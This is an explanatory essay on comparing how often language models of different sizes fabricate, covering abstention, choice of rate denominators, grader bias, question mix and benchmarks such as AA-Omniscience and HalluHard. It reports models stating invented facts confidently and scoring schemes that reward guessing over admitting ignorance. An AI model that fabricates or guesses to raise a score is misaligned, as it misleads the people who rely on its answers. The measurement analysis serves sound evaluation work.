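# Comparing how often language models of different sizes fabricate, and how test design shapes the result

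## What it means to compare fabrication across model sizes

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can produce false output that reads exactly like its true output, such as a wrong birthday or installation instructions for a software package that nobody has published. A fabrication is a specific claim stated as fact that is false or that the permitted sources do not support. Many papers call it hallucination. Developers release models in a range of sizes, and the larger ones cost more to run, so whether a larger model fabricates less matters to users as well as researchers.

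Published studies disagree about how fabrication changes with model size. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reported that the largest models tested were generally the least truthful. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models fabricated less in two product lines, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found no consistent trend in Meta's Llama 3.1, whose middle size fabricated more than both the smallest and the largest. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tested models with questions about concepts that do not exist, found that fabrication rates in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models generally fell with size but rose again at the largest.

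These results could all be correct, because the studies used different questions and models and counted different things as failures.

### Size, probabilities and training

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. "8B" in a model's name means eight billion parameters. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name. Its members usually have similar training, so a family is a natural place to look for an effect of size. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters to produce any given piece of text, so their "size" can mean either the total or the active number. Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the total better predicted how many facts such a model could recall. Neither number is public for many commercial models, and Fan and colleagues rely on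 the product names when they call GPT-5 larger than GPT-5-mini.

A model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a procedure called decoding picks one, and that token is added to the text before the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, a high one spreads it out, and temperature zero amounts to greedy decoding. A particular choice of such settings is called a sampling strategy. A model therefore has probabilities over many possible answers to a question, and the tester sees only the one that decoding produces.

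Those probabilities come from two stages of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in this text are not labeled true or false. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, and a model that has not learned the date can still produce something that looks like one. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length or decline a question. It can also teach the model to guess, because under a score that counts only right answers, a random birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

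### Three outcomes of a question

A factual question with one right answer can end in three ways. The model gives the correct answer, it fabricates one, or it abstains, which means that it declines to state a fact. The three shares add up to 100%, so accuracy alone says nothing about how the remainder divides. OpenAI gives a striking case from SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Abstained |
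|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models are nearly equal in accuracy, but one fabricates almost three times as often as the other, almost entirely because it abstains less often.

Some answers don't fit neatly into any of the three categories, so graders need rules for them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, added a category for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave models impossible programming requests and counted a response as a fabrication if it warned that the task was impossible but supplied code anyway. Lin and colleagues scored "I don't know" as truthful, and they scored informativeness separately because a model that answered "No comment" to everything would get full marks for truthfulness. Jung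 and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 still contained false or invented claims about related matters.

### Knowledge, readiness to answer, and measurement

A single fabrication score can mix several things, including the model's knowledge and its readiness to answer. Knowledge here means how often the model can give the right answer. Readiness to answer means how often it states something specific when it does not give the right answer.

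 The rest is measurement: how the tester drew the answers and how the grader sorted them.

An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose a tester asks a small and a large model in which year a minor bridge opened, and the right answer is 1887. Treat each possible answer as a single token, and suppose the models assign these probabilities:

| Answer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
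| 1887 (correct) | 5% | 40% |
| Some other year (fabricated) | 35% | 50% |
| "I don't know" (abstained) | 60% | 10% |

Suppose also that no single wrong year has a probability above 15% in either model. The large model clearly contains more information about the correct year. It is also much more likely to guess when it does not produce 1887, naming a wrong year in 50 of 60 such cases, against 35 of 95 for the small model. If it guessed only as often as the small model in those cases, it would fabricate about 22% of the time instead of 50%.

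Three testers could compare these same two models and reach different conclusions. The first draws many answers at random, leaving the probabilities unchanged, and counts the wrong years. The rate is 35% for the small model and 50% for the large one, so the larger model looks worse. The second uses greedy decoding, and the small model abstains while the large one answers 1887. Neither fabricates, so size seems to make no difference. The third also draws at random but counts every response except 1887 as a failure. The failure rate is 95% for the small model and 60% for the large one, so the larger model looks better.

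There is decent evidence that knowledge and readiness to answer vary separately. Li asked a large collection of models 1,400 questions of graded obscurity and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, while readiness to answer depended heavily on who had trained the model and when. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini failed to answer the most obscure questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time and refused the rest. The nano and mini versions of GPT-5, from the same developer, gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases. Size may still play some part, since Google's smaller Gemma models almost never declined while its larger models varied widely. The study is a one-author preprint, and outside readers found a discrepancy in the scoring of an earlier version, which Li then revised. The split between wrong answers and refusals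 is a simple count that does not use the disputed scoring, so I would not discount it much for that reason.

The same separation appears when models answer from supplied documents. In Roig's test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, yet invented an answer to 53% of the questions about things the documents did not contain. Greater knowledge can also make abstaining harder. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model with no Māori can simply decline, but a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

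Separating the two is harder in practice than in the invented table, because a refusal hides the answer the model might have given. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On one of the harder levels, the newer model refused 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Li plausibly attributes most of the gap in accuracy to refusals, but concedes that nobody can directly measure whether the newer model still has the facts. Lin and colleagues similarly conceded in 2021 that it is hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it might give under another prompt.

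Drawing only one answer per prompt also makes results less reliable. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports on small models that answered the same prompts repeatedly. Even on prompts a model had shown it could answer correctly, between 66% and 88% of its answers were wrong, depending on the model. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how often a model answers a prompt correctly, and a wrong one does not establish that it can't.

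### Disposition as a profile

People who ask whether larger models fabricate more usually want to know about the models' disposition to fabricate, which is more lasting than a score. This disposition is a matter of what a model would output under various conditions, including some that a tester may never try. Similarly, a glass is fragile because it would break if it fell, even if it never does. Calling this a disposition does not imply that the model has a motive or intention.

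A model's disposition to fabricate can be defined fairly exactly. Let *p*(*q*, *w*, *s*) be the probability that the model fabricates when given question *q* in wording *w* under decoding settings *s*. The disposition is the whole collection of these probabilities over a stated range of questions, wordings and settings, and a test reports an average over part of that collection. With 1,000 questions, ten wordings and four temperatures, the collection contains 40,000 probabilities. A test that uses one wording and one temperature covers only 1,000 of them, and if it samples a single answer per question, it records only whether the model fabricated in that answer, which isn't enough to determine the probability.

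This matters because the probabilities vary a great deal from one condition to another. Across the 17 models that Dasu and colleagues tested, the choice of request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of model only 15%. Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question raised fabrication by 21 points. Jung and Gonen found that six models fabricated 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented concept existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The amount of accompanying text can have an even larger effect. GLM 4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, fabricated on 7% of Roig's questions about absent information when given 32,000 tokens of documents, and on about 70% when given 200,000.

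The effect of model size depends on the kind of request and the kind of error being measured. Between the smallest and largest groups of models in Dasu and colleagues' study, fabrication fell from 84% to 32% on requests that were impossible in theory, such as an algorithm that would violate a proven limit, but only from 88% to 61% on requests involving plausible but nonexistent packages and features. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which used questions about real entities, failures to recognise the entity dropped from about 55% in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in larger commercial models, while errors in the details declined much less. A figure for how much less larger models fabricate is therefore incomplete without the test conditions. Lin and colleagues likewise warned that a good result on their own test would not show that a model was equally truthful on other kinds of task.

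### The choices a tester makes

The tester has to define the fabrication rate first, because the definition determines whether an abstention counts as a success, a failure or neither, and therefore which model can score better. The tester then chooses the questions, which may concern common misconceptions, obscure facts or things that do not exist. The result also depends on whether the questions were selected because a particular model had got them wrong. Next, the tester picks models that ideally differ in size and little else, which is difficult because post-training strongly affects how readily a model answers. The decoding settings determine which of a model's possible answers the grader sees. Finally, the number of questions, and of answers sampled for each, limits how small a difference between two models the test can detect.

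## Choosing the rate and its denominator

After sorting a model's answers into *C* correct, *F* fabricated and *A* abstained, a tester still has to choose what to divide *F* by. The overall fabrication rate, *F*/(*C* + *F* + *A*), divides by all the questions asked. The rate among attempts, *F*/(*C* + *F*), divides by the questions the model tried to answer. The rate when not correct, *F*/(*F* + *A*), divides by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions.

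Suppose a small and a large model each receive the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Fabricated | 40 | 30 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Overall fabrication rate | 40% | 30% |
| Rate among attempts | 67% | 33% |
| Rate when not correct | 50% | 75% |

The large model fabricates 25% less often than the small model across all questions and 50% less often among the questions each model attempts, but 50% more often among the questions each doesn't answer correctly. A journalist could truthfully report any of these three comparisons.

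The choice of rate depends on its purpose. The overall rate is most useful to someone who plans to ask a model a similar mix of questions and can't check the answers. Someone who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it needs the rate among attempts. The rate when not correct comes closest to measuring how readily a model answers.

If two models have the same accuracy, all three rates rank them the same way, because every rate then rises with *F*. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini have nearly equal accuracy, and o4-mini has the higher rate on all three measures: 75% against 26% overall, 76% against 54% among attempts, and 99% against 33% when not correct. The rates can rank two models differently only when their accuracy differs. Larger models are usually more accurate than smaller ones, so the choice of denominator matters more in comparisons of size than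 in most others.

The overall rate equals the share of questions not answered correctly multiplied by the rate when not correct. For the small model above, that is 80% times 50%, or 40%, and for the large model it is 40% times 75%, or 30%. Because the large model answers 60% of questions correctly, its overall rate can't exceed the small model's 40%, even if it never abstains. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the last, its rate when not correct is 100% and its overall rate is 1%.

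The overall fabrication rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that always abstains has a fabrication rate of zero. If a study publishes its counts of correct answers, fabrications and abstentions, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### Different questions in the denominator

The rate when not correct is calculated over different questions for each model. In the example, the denominator is 80 questions for the small model and 40 for the large one. Those 40 are harder on average because the large model answered the easier ones correctly.

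Suppose for simplicity that the large model correctly answers everything the small one does. The small model's 80 failures then consist of 40 questions that the large model answers correctly and 40 that both models fail. We can't tell from the totals how the small model's 40 fabrications divide between these groups. If 30 were on the questions both models fail, the two models would fabricate equally often on those questions, and the whole difference between 50% and 75% would come from the easier ones. If only 10 were, the large model would fabricate three times as often as the small one on the same questions, a bigger difference than the one between the published rates.

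A difficult question may lead a model to abstain if it concerns a completely unfamiliar name, or to guess if it asks for an obscure detail about a familiar subject. A tester who has kept both models' answers to each question can check how this affects the comparison by computing the rate only on questions that both models failed to answer correctly.

One advantage of the rate when not correct is that adding easy questions to a test doesn't lower it. If the tester adds 100 questions that both models answer correctly, the overall rates fall to 20% and 15% and the rates among attempts fall to 25% and 16%, making both models look safer, but the rates when not correct stay at 50% and 75%.

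### AA-Omniscience

In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, report a "hallucination rate" that is a rate when not correct. The original test of November 2025 has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a name. Models work without search or other tools. They are prompted to give only the answer and to make it clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

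A second language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers in those categories, the two main measures are:

- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Partly correct answers lower the hallucination rate slightly because they are included in its denominator but don't count as fabrications. The Index is accuracy minus the overall fabrication rate, in percentage points, so subtracting the Index from accuracy gives the overall fabrication rate.

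GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly, so its rate over all questions was about 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which gives a rate of about 22% over all questions. Among attempted questions, the two models' rates were nearly equal, at about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku, leaving aside partly correct answers. Haiku's answers were no more trustworthy than GPT-5's, but its rate over all questions was lower because it answered far less often.

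Jackson and colleagues also plotted results against size for open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Size alone was not enough to predict the Index. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with nine billion parameters, had a higher Index than models of similar or larger size.

If accuracy rises with model size while the rate when not correct stays flat, the overall rate falls, because larger models have fewer questions left on which to fabricate. This result is therefore not evidence that larger models fabricate as much as smaller ones. The Index results are stronger evidence, because a larger model with higher accuracy but a lower Index than a smaller one must fabricate on a larger share of all questions. Some of the models that Nemotron Nano beat may fit that description, but a few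 exceptions would not establish a trend.

Later results on the same test show the same pattern as the invented example. Artificial Analysis (2026) published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave figures for a Z.ai model in June. In the table below, the overall rates and the rates among attempts are calculated from the published figures.

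| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.6% | 25.1% |
| Rate when not correct | 35.9% | 28.1% |
| Overall fabrication rate | about 19% | about 21% |
| Rate among attempts | about 29% | about 45% |

GLM-5.2 has a lower fabrication rate than Opus 4.8 when not correct, but Opus 4.8 has a slightly lower rate overall and a much lower rate among attempts. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) used the rate when not correct to argue that very large models hallucinate more, citing 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Opus 4.8 and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the overall rate, GLM-5.2 does slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but still better than GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so a hallucination rate of 86% means that it fabricated on about 37% of all questions.

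Even there, the evidence about size is weak. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters in total, but the sizes of the other two models are outside estimates, and each of the three comes from a different developer.

Some very small models do extremely well on the rate when not correct. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. When it didn't answer correctly, it almost always admitted it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. The rate doesn't measure how much the model knew. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an Index of 43, so it fabricated on about 24% of all questions, or 73% of those it did not answer correctly.

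In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous questions and added new ones. It also switched the grader from a Google model to an OpenAI one. The company warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

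On the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score (the new name for the Index) was 46, so it fabricated on about 22% of questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59% and an overall fabrication rate of about 5%. Carbon answered somewhat fewer questions correctly than Fable but fabricated about a fifth as often, so a model can be highly accurate without guessing at every question it can't answer.

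### Permission to abstain, and the price of an error

All of these figures come from a prompt that invites abstention. If the prompt forbids it, *A* is zero and every incorrect answer counts as a fabrication. The overall rate and the rate among attempts then both equal 100% minus accuracy, and the rate when not correct is 100% for any model that makes a mistake.

Forbidding abstention can also greatly widen the gap between sizes. Suppose the two models in the first example have to guess where they previously abstained, and one guess in ten is right. The small model's 40 abstentions become 4 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, raising its overall rate to 76%. The large model's 10 abstentions become 1 correct answer and 9 wrong ones, raising its rate to 39%. The gap grows from 10 points to 37, though neither model has changed. A forced guess also may not count as a fabrication, since the tester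 asked for it.

An accuracy score rewards guessing, as the birthday example showed, even when the prompt allows the model to abstain. OpenAI argues that most tests rank models by accuracy, which gives developers a reason to build models that guess. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

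OpenAI recommends penalising confident errors more than uncertainty and giving partial credit for appropriate expressions of doubt. It adds that a few specialised hallucination tests would have little effect as long as hundreds of other prominent tests still reward guessing.

In the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Adam Kalai and three co-authors go further and propose stating the penalty for errors in the prompt itself, so that a model could use it to decide whether to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and an error loses *k* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of one point, it should answer when *p* is above 50%, and with a penalty of three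 points, when *p* is above 75%.

The Omniscience Index deducts one point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to half a point, partly because a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 they tested. The lower penalty would reduce the break-even confidence to one in three. In their prompt, they tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows this instruction sensibly, but it misses points it would have gained on average by answering some of the questions it declined.

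A stated penalty removes that ambiguity, but then the test partly measures how well models follow instructions. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and are equally able to judge when they are likely to be right, but only one adjusts its caution to the stated penalty. That model will fabricate less on a test with a high penalty, but perhaps no less in ordinary use, where people rarely mention penalties. If larger models follow instructions more closely, which is plausible, part of their lower fabrication rate on the test could come from following the prompt rather than from a weaker tendency to fabricate.

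The proposal is still useful despite this objection, because someone who plans to put such an instruction in a product wants to know whether the model will obey it. To compare sizes, it makes sense to ask the same questions with no stated penalty and with several different ones. If a model abstains equally often under all of them, it isn't using the penalty. If the larger model fabricates less only when the prompt states a penalty, its advantage depends on the instruction.

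### Answers with many claims

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, and testers usually divide the number of unsupported claims by the total number in the answer. This is a rate among attempts, with claims counted instead of questions. The rate when not correct has no obvious counterpart for these answers, because a model can leave out a fact it doesn't know without saying so, and testers can't count all such omissions.

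Answer length can also change which model looks better. Suppose a small model writes five claims per answer and 15% of them are false, while a large model writes twenty and 8% are false. The large model has the lower rate per claim, but if errors occur independently, 81% of its answers contain at least one false claim, compared with 56% of the small model's.

The fabrication rate also depends on which part of the answer is measured. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, Chakrabarti argued that larger models start their answers with fewer fabrications but deteriorate faster as they go on. The study covers eleven models from three families, with the widest range of sizes in Alibaba's Qwen3. The models wrote long factual answers, and Claude, with access to web search, judged whether each claim had support. Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims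 at the start of an answer and the relative rise in that share from start to end, which the paper calls degradation.

The table below shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts covering 401 topics. The last two columns apply the relative rises to the starting rates. They are approximate because the rises and starting rates come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in points |
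|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

The largest model has a smaller share of unsupported claims than the smallest at both the start and the end of the answer. It finishes at about 28%, and the smallest finishes at about 72%. Its relative rise, however, is eleven times the smallest model's, which fits the paper's subtitle, that hallucinations "snowball faster in bigger language models". The unsupported share averaged over whole answers, which doesn't depend on the fits, also falls with each step up in model size, from 63% in the smallest model to 25% in the largest.

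A low starting rate makes a relative rise look large, and a high one limits how large the rise can be. If 63% of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, that rate can rise by at most 59%, because every claim is then unsupported. The same problem affects the paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, which matches the results for biographies. In those results, the 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 90.1% and rose by 5.8%, out of a possible 11%. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 13.8% and rose by 229.6%. In percentage points, the rises were about 5 and 32, a sixfold difference, which is still substantial.

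Part of Chakrabarti's argument still holds with absolute rates. On LongFact++, the share of unsupported claims fell by a factor of 5.7 between the smallest and largest models at the start of answers, but only by a factor of 2.6 at the end. A comparison based on short answers could therefore overstate how much a larger model helps with long ones. Larger models also did not always do better, since the 32-billion-parameter model had a slightly higher share of unsupported claims than the 14-billion-parameter one on biographies and on a set of topics drawn from real chatbot conversations.

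Errors also cluster more in the larger models. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest of these models (0.6 billion parameters) to 29% in the largest (8 billion). After an unsupported claim, the chance was 1.08 times as high in the smallest and 1.71 times as high in the largest, which implies roughly 80% and 50%. The largest model again does better after either kind of claim, but its risk rises by about 21 percentage points after an error, compared with about 6 for the smallest.

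This could mean that one fabrication leads to the next, or that some topics are harder and produce errors throughout the answer. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. That weakens the second explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the topics of those answers still vary in difficulty.

Chakrabarti also tried to reduce later errors by intervening in decoding. A stronger model, called the oracle, ran alongside the model under test. For each candidate token, the procedure calculated a disagreement *δ*, the logarithm of the tested model's probability minus the logarithm of the oracle's. Where the models diverged beyond a threshold, it replaced the tested model's probability *p*(*x*) for token *x* with one proportional to

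*p*(*x*) · exp(−*λ*(*δ*(*x*) − *μ*)² + *νδ*(*x*)).

Here *μ* is the average disagreement. The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement lies from that average, and *λ* controls how strongly. The procedure chooses *ν* at each step to keep the average disagreement between the models the same, so the intervention narrows only the spread. With the best setting for each of six models from the three families, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 13–33 percentage points (35–74% in relative terms).

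The trained parameters did not change, so these fabrications depended at least partly on how decoding used the model's probabilities. The tested model may still have lacked the relevant knowledge, because the oracle supplies information at every intervention. A token is more likely to be a mistake if the tested model gives it much more probability than a stronger model does. Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling on what such control could achieve, and ordinary decoding settings have no oracle.

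### When the grader's mistakes depend on style

Chakrabarti's figures also depend on Claude's judgement of each claim. The paper lists a human spot check as future work and notes that claims early in an answer are the most sensitive to the verifier's mistakes. Small errors there would greatly change the relative rise. If the largest Qwen3 model's starting rate were 14% instead of 11%, the same finishing rate of 28% would be a rise of about 100%, not 153%.

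Grader error distorts a comparison less when it affects all models equally. Suppose a grader catches 93% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. True overall rates of 40% and 30% would then be measured as about 40% and 31%, so the gap would shrink slightly and the order would stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders in its main suite of tests in August, it reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings, as expected if most of the old errors affected all models about equally.

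Uneven errors can arise when models write differently, and the grader instructions in AA-Omniscience let style affect a grade in several ways. In one worked example, a model says it doesn't know and then offers two names, one of them right, and the grader must mark the answer as not attempted. A model that flatly states a wrong name is counted as fabricating, but one that first says it doesn't know may be counted as only abstaining. This is reasonable if the hedge is sincere, since a fabrication is a claim stated as fact, but less so if the model attaches the same hedge to every answer.

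The amount of detail in an answer also affects its grade. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0", even though the instructions elsewhere count an accurate answer with too little detail as partly correct. They also count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is "28 million". Two models that have learned the same facts can therefore get different grades if one habitually adds or drops a digit.

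Such habits could reverse the result of the first example. Suppose the small model begins 12 of its 40 wrong answers with "I don't know for certain, but", and the grader counts them as abstentions. The small model's overall rate drops from 40% to 28%, just below the large model's 30%.

A good overall score for the grader would not reveal this. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) had language models judge claims about his own life, where he knew the truth, and found that leading models could reach an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of fabrications that a judge catches with the share of flagged claims that really are fabricated. A judge could score 0.93 with both at 93%, or by flagging no true claims and missing 13% of the fabrications. Those misses might be spread evenly across the tested models or fall mostly on one with a cautious style. Jackson and colleagues chose their original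 grader because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did, but they don't give its error rate for each model they tested.

A tester can estimate those error rates by hand-grading a random sample of each model's answers, including those the automatic grader marked as correct or as abstentions. If the automatic grader flags a share *s* of a model's fabrications and a share *f* of its other answers, a measured overall rate *m* corresponds to a true rate of (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). In the hedging model example, if human graders decide that the 12 hedged answers were fabrications, *s* is 70%, *f* is zero, and the corrected rate is 40% instead of 28%.

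## Choosing the kinds of question

Tests of fabrication mostly use four kinds of question, and there are different reasons to expect model size to matter for each:

| Kind of question | Example | Response that avoids fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure true fact | The dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist | The right figures, or "I don't know" |
| Invented entity | The height of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist | "I don't know of a mountain with that name" |
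| Unanswerable or underspecified question | The dose of a drug, per kilogram, for a dog of unstated weight | A request for the dog's weight |
| Question about a supplied document | A sales figure that may or may not be in an attached report | The figure in the report, or a statement that the report doesn't give one |

Questions built on popular misconceptions, as in TruthfulQA, raise a separate problem, because the training text may contain the false answer many times.

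Questions about obscure facts mainly test what a model stored during training. Larger models store more, so they should answer more of these questions correctly and have fewer chances to fabricate. Size should help most with moderately obscure facts, because it makes no difference on facts that every model knows or that no model learned. Fan and colleagues note that what counts as niche knowledge also depends on a model's training data and its cutoff date.

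A question about an invented entity has no right answer, so a model avoids fabricating only if it detects that it has no information about the entity and reports this. Greater model size could make fabrication more or less likely. A model with more knowledge of what exists has better grounds for treating an unfamiliar name as suspect, but it also has more material about similar things from which to build a plausible description.

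These questions also simplify the choice of rate. No answer counts as correct, so the overall rate equals the rate when not correct, and the rate among attempts is 100% for any model that answers at all. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes questions about historical events that models should decline. Every answer from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and from GPT-3.5 was a fabrication, but Alpaca answered 87% of the questions and GPT-3.5 answered 4%. In the same study, larger Llama models generally fabricated less on tasks that called for an answer, with lower rates on four of six, but size made no similar difference on tasks that called for a refusal.

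A model may already have all the general knowledge it needs to answer an underspecified question. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog but leave out the dog's weight, which the model needs to multiply by the dose per kilogram. Storing more facts should therefore help little. Better reasoning might help the model notice the missing information, unless training has also taught it to always give a definite answer.

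When a question comes with a document, the model has to read it accurately and add nothing. Larger models should read better. But a true statement still counts as a fabrication if the document doesn't support it, and a model with more stored knowledge has more such statements to add. Fan and colleagues object that these tests depend heavily on whether a model follows an instruction to use only the document, so they may not cleanly measure its tendency to fabricate.

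### How the mix decides the winner

Suppose a small model fabricates on 60% of questions about obscure facts and 10% of questions about invented entities, and a large model on 40% and 25%. If a test combines both kinds of question, each model's overall rate is a weighted average of its two rates. If 80% of the questions are about obscure facts, the small model's overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

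| Share of obscure facts | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 37% |
| 43% | about 31% | about 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% |

The larger model looks clearly better in the top row and clearly worse in the bottom row only because the mix of questions changes. If the larger model leads by *a* points on obscure facts and trails by *b* points on invented entities, the two models tie when obscure facts make up *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the test. Here that is 15/35, or about 43%. If one model is better on both kinds of question, it scores higher with any mix, but the mix still affects how large the gap looks.

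A combined fabrication rate makes sense if the test's mix of questions matches what people will ask. Otherwise it is safer to publish a rate for each kind of question, so readers can work out the average for their own mix.

Dasu and colleagues tested language models on impossible programming requests. Two of them, the gpt-oss models, share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Each fabricated on 46% of all requests. On requests that were impossible in theory, the larger model fabricated 26% of the time and the smaller one 30%. On requests involving plausible but nonexistent packages and features, the rates were 80% and 79%. If the test had included a larger share of theoretical requests, the larger model would have had the lower overall rate.

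Fabrication rates also varied among the plausible requests. On invented packages for JavaScript and Rust, the largest models still fabricated 85% of the time. Across all the models, the correlation between size and fabrication on these packages was −0.43 (*p* = 0.083), which is weak evidence that larger models do better. MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters, fabricated 50% of the time on these packages and 31% on plausible requests as a whole. No other model improved substantially on the packages, so MiniMax-M3's size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

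### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test long, detailed answers in fields where errors can have serious consequences. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model generates a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Except in coding, the prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

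An automatic grader extracts the claims, searches the web and reads the full text of the sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a fabrication if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. In coding, where answers rarely cite anything, the grader instead flags a whole response if it contains an invented package, import or function. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields and sampled five claims per response, for up to 1,500 claims per field. For coding, they graded all 600 responses.

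Without web search, the average rate falls at each step from the cheapest model in a product line to the most expensive:

| Field | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Legal | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Coding | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
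| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medical | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

The average gives the four fields equal weight, and a different weighting would change the gap between models. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the rate falls by about 23 points if we average only law and coding, and by about 4 points if we average only research and medicine. Nearly every claim in research and medicine failed whichever model made it, which left little room for a difference.

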